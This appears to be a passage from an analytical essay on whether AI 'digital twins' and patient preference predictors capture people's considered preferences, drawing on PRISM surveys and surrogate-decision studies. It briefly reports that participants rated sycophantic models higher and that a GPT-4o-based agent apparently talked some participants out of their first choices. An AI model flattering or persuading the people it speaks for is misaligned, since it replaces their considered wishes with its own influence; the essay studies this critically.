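People's general statements were far more stable. When participants reread the instructions for an AI that they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When they were given the chance to edit their instructions, 46.8% made changes, usually small ones.

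This comes closest to a reflective preference, because people were judging their own earlier answers. But the test was easy, because nearly everyone in PRISM wanted factual and helpful responses, so many participants might have endorsed a stranger's statement too. Researchers could measure how much of the 92% was specific to each person by also showing participants a stranger's statement.

People with stable principles can still give inconsistent ratings. Someone may always want balanced answers but judge the same answer balanced at one time and unbalanced at another. Ratings can also conflict with principles. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models, but few people would probably ask for flattery when describing how an AI should behave.

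### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient can no longer make decisions. In the United States, the usual standard is substituted judgement, in which a relative or other representative tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies that asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and asked their representatives to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

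Shalowitz and colleagues compared the representatives with a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the representatives 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, but the representatives, who knew the patient, did no better on them than a rule that treats everyone alike.

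*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* found even less evidence that representatives knew the individual's preferences, in a study of stroke scenarios with 200 pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, representatives were right 96% of the time, but predicting that everyone wanted the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, representatives were right 87% of the time, but predicting that everyone would refuse the procedure would have been right 90.5% of the time.

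Shalowitz and colleagues proposed that doctors could consult a computer program that predicts a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that this would not respect patients' autonomy, even if it were accurate, because the prediction would not rest on the patient's own values and reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, health records, answers to questions about treatment, and choices between options designed to bring out the patient's values. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how they would want others to make the decision, including how much say their family should have.

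Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's records contain relevant statements, the family and doctors would do better to read those directly than to use such a model, because fine-tuning loses who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, Marchegiani argues, the model's answer will reflect patterns in the general population but appear to be the patient's. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would show the patient's own words with their date and context.

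The dilemma does not cover records that contain only faint clues. Park and colleagues' interview twins suggested that a model may learn something from remarks that no search would pick out. But a family could not easily check a prediction based on such remarks, and it would not meet Marchegiani's requirement that the evidence directly express the patient's values.

Both sides of this debate overstate how accurate Park and colleagues' agents were. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, cites an accuracy of about 85%, and Marchegiani says the agents inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time. The 85% is a normalised accuracy, and the agents matched 69% of people's answers.

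*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) is a more relevant test. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It trained three conventional machine-learning models, one on demographic facts, one on data likely to be in health records, and one on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was 70.6% accurate. How much this shows about predicting individuals depends on how many participants gave the more common answer.

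Even a very accurate model of this kind would only predict what people say about an imagined future. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully check a prediction for a patient who has lost capacity, because the patient cannot answer, may die, and may have changed by the time they recover. They argue that the same is true of relatives' predictions, so the fair test is to compare methods on people who can still answer. That would show which method best predicts stated preferences. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so the method that best predicts a patient's earlier answer may not be the best guide to what they want later.

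Hospital records do not solve the problem either. In a BMJ blog post, researchers who set out to build a resuscitation predictor describe struggling to decide whether it should predict the instructions patients had on file or the ones they would have wanted. Only the instructions on file are available as training data.

### When the prediction changes the answer

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an agent based on GPT-4o to speak for them. Each person decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The agent's decision matched the person's 86.7% of the time.

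Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that in about 12% of cases the agent opposed the participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning. If the agent's 86.7% agreement score includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about 75% of the time. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating 86.7% as a measure of success, because people may simply have gone along with the agent. The agent may have helped some participants work out what they wanted and talked others into something they did not want, but the agreement score would be the same either way.

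### What would show that an answer is considered?

Retest consistency measures whether a person repeats an answer, but it doesn't reveal their reasons. Suppose Ben always refuses resuscitation because he believes that it nearly always leaves people in a coma. His answers are perfectly consistent, and a digital twin that predicts refusal gets a perfect score. If he would change his mind on learning the real odds, the twin has predicted his answer but not his reflective preference. Conversely, someone who thinks hard between two surveys and changes their answer for good reasons looks unreliable by this measure.

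People can also give consistent answers to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person's ratings may be very stable, but a model that learns them will not learn what the person finds emotionally supportive.

A twin that predicts people's first answers well may still be poor at predicting what they would answer after careful thought. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question, and 30 of them would change their answer after thinking it over. A twin that predicts 80 of the first answers correctly could be right about as few as 50 of the considered answers or as many as 90. It gets 50 if all 20 of its errors are about people who would not change their minds, and 90 if they are all about people who would.

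To find out where a real twin falls in that range, researchers would have to collect considered answers as well as first ones. They could record people's first answers, generate the twins' predictions from information collected beforehand, and then randomly choose half the people to reflect on the question. That group would get accurate information, arguments on both sides, and time to discuss the question with people they trust before answering again. The other half would answer again after the same interval without any of this, to show how many answers change anyway.

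The researchers would also need to separate reflection from persuasion. They could vary which side's arguments people hear last and check whether this affects the final answers. Some weeks later, they could show all participants their first and latest answers, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they stand by and why. For choices that people can actually make, such as paying for a subscription, the study should also record what they do. The most informative participants would be those who changed their minds after reflecting and kept the new answer, because a twin cannot match both of their answers to a yes/no question.

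This matters for any AI system that acts on someone's behalf, because it may carry out a preference the person would reject on reflection. Unlike a doctor with an unconscious patient, an assistant can usually ask the person what they want. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a model could draft a person's instructions for future care, which the person would then correct while still able to. An assistant could likewise propose a decision and wait for approval, especially when the decision would be hard to undo. However, the experience of Sim and colleagues' participants suggests that a draft can influence what people approve.

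People also have preferences about how a system learns what they want. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use their explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 on average, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits at 53. So a person might not want a twin built from their old messages, even if it predicted their choices well.
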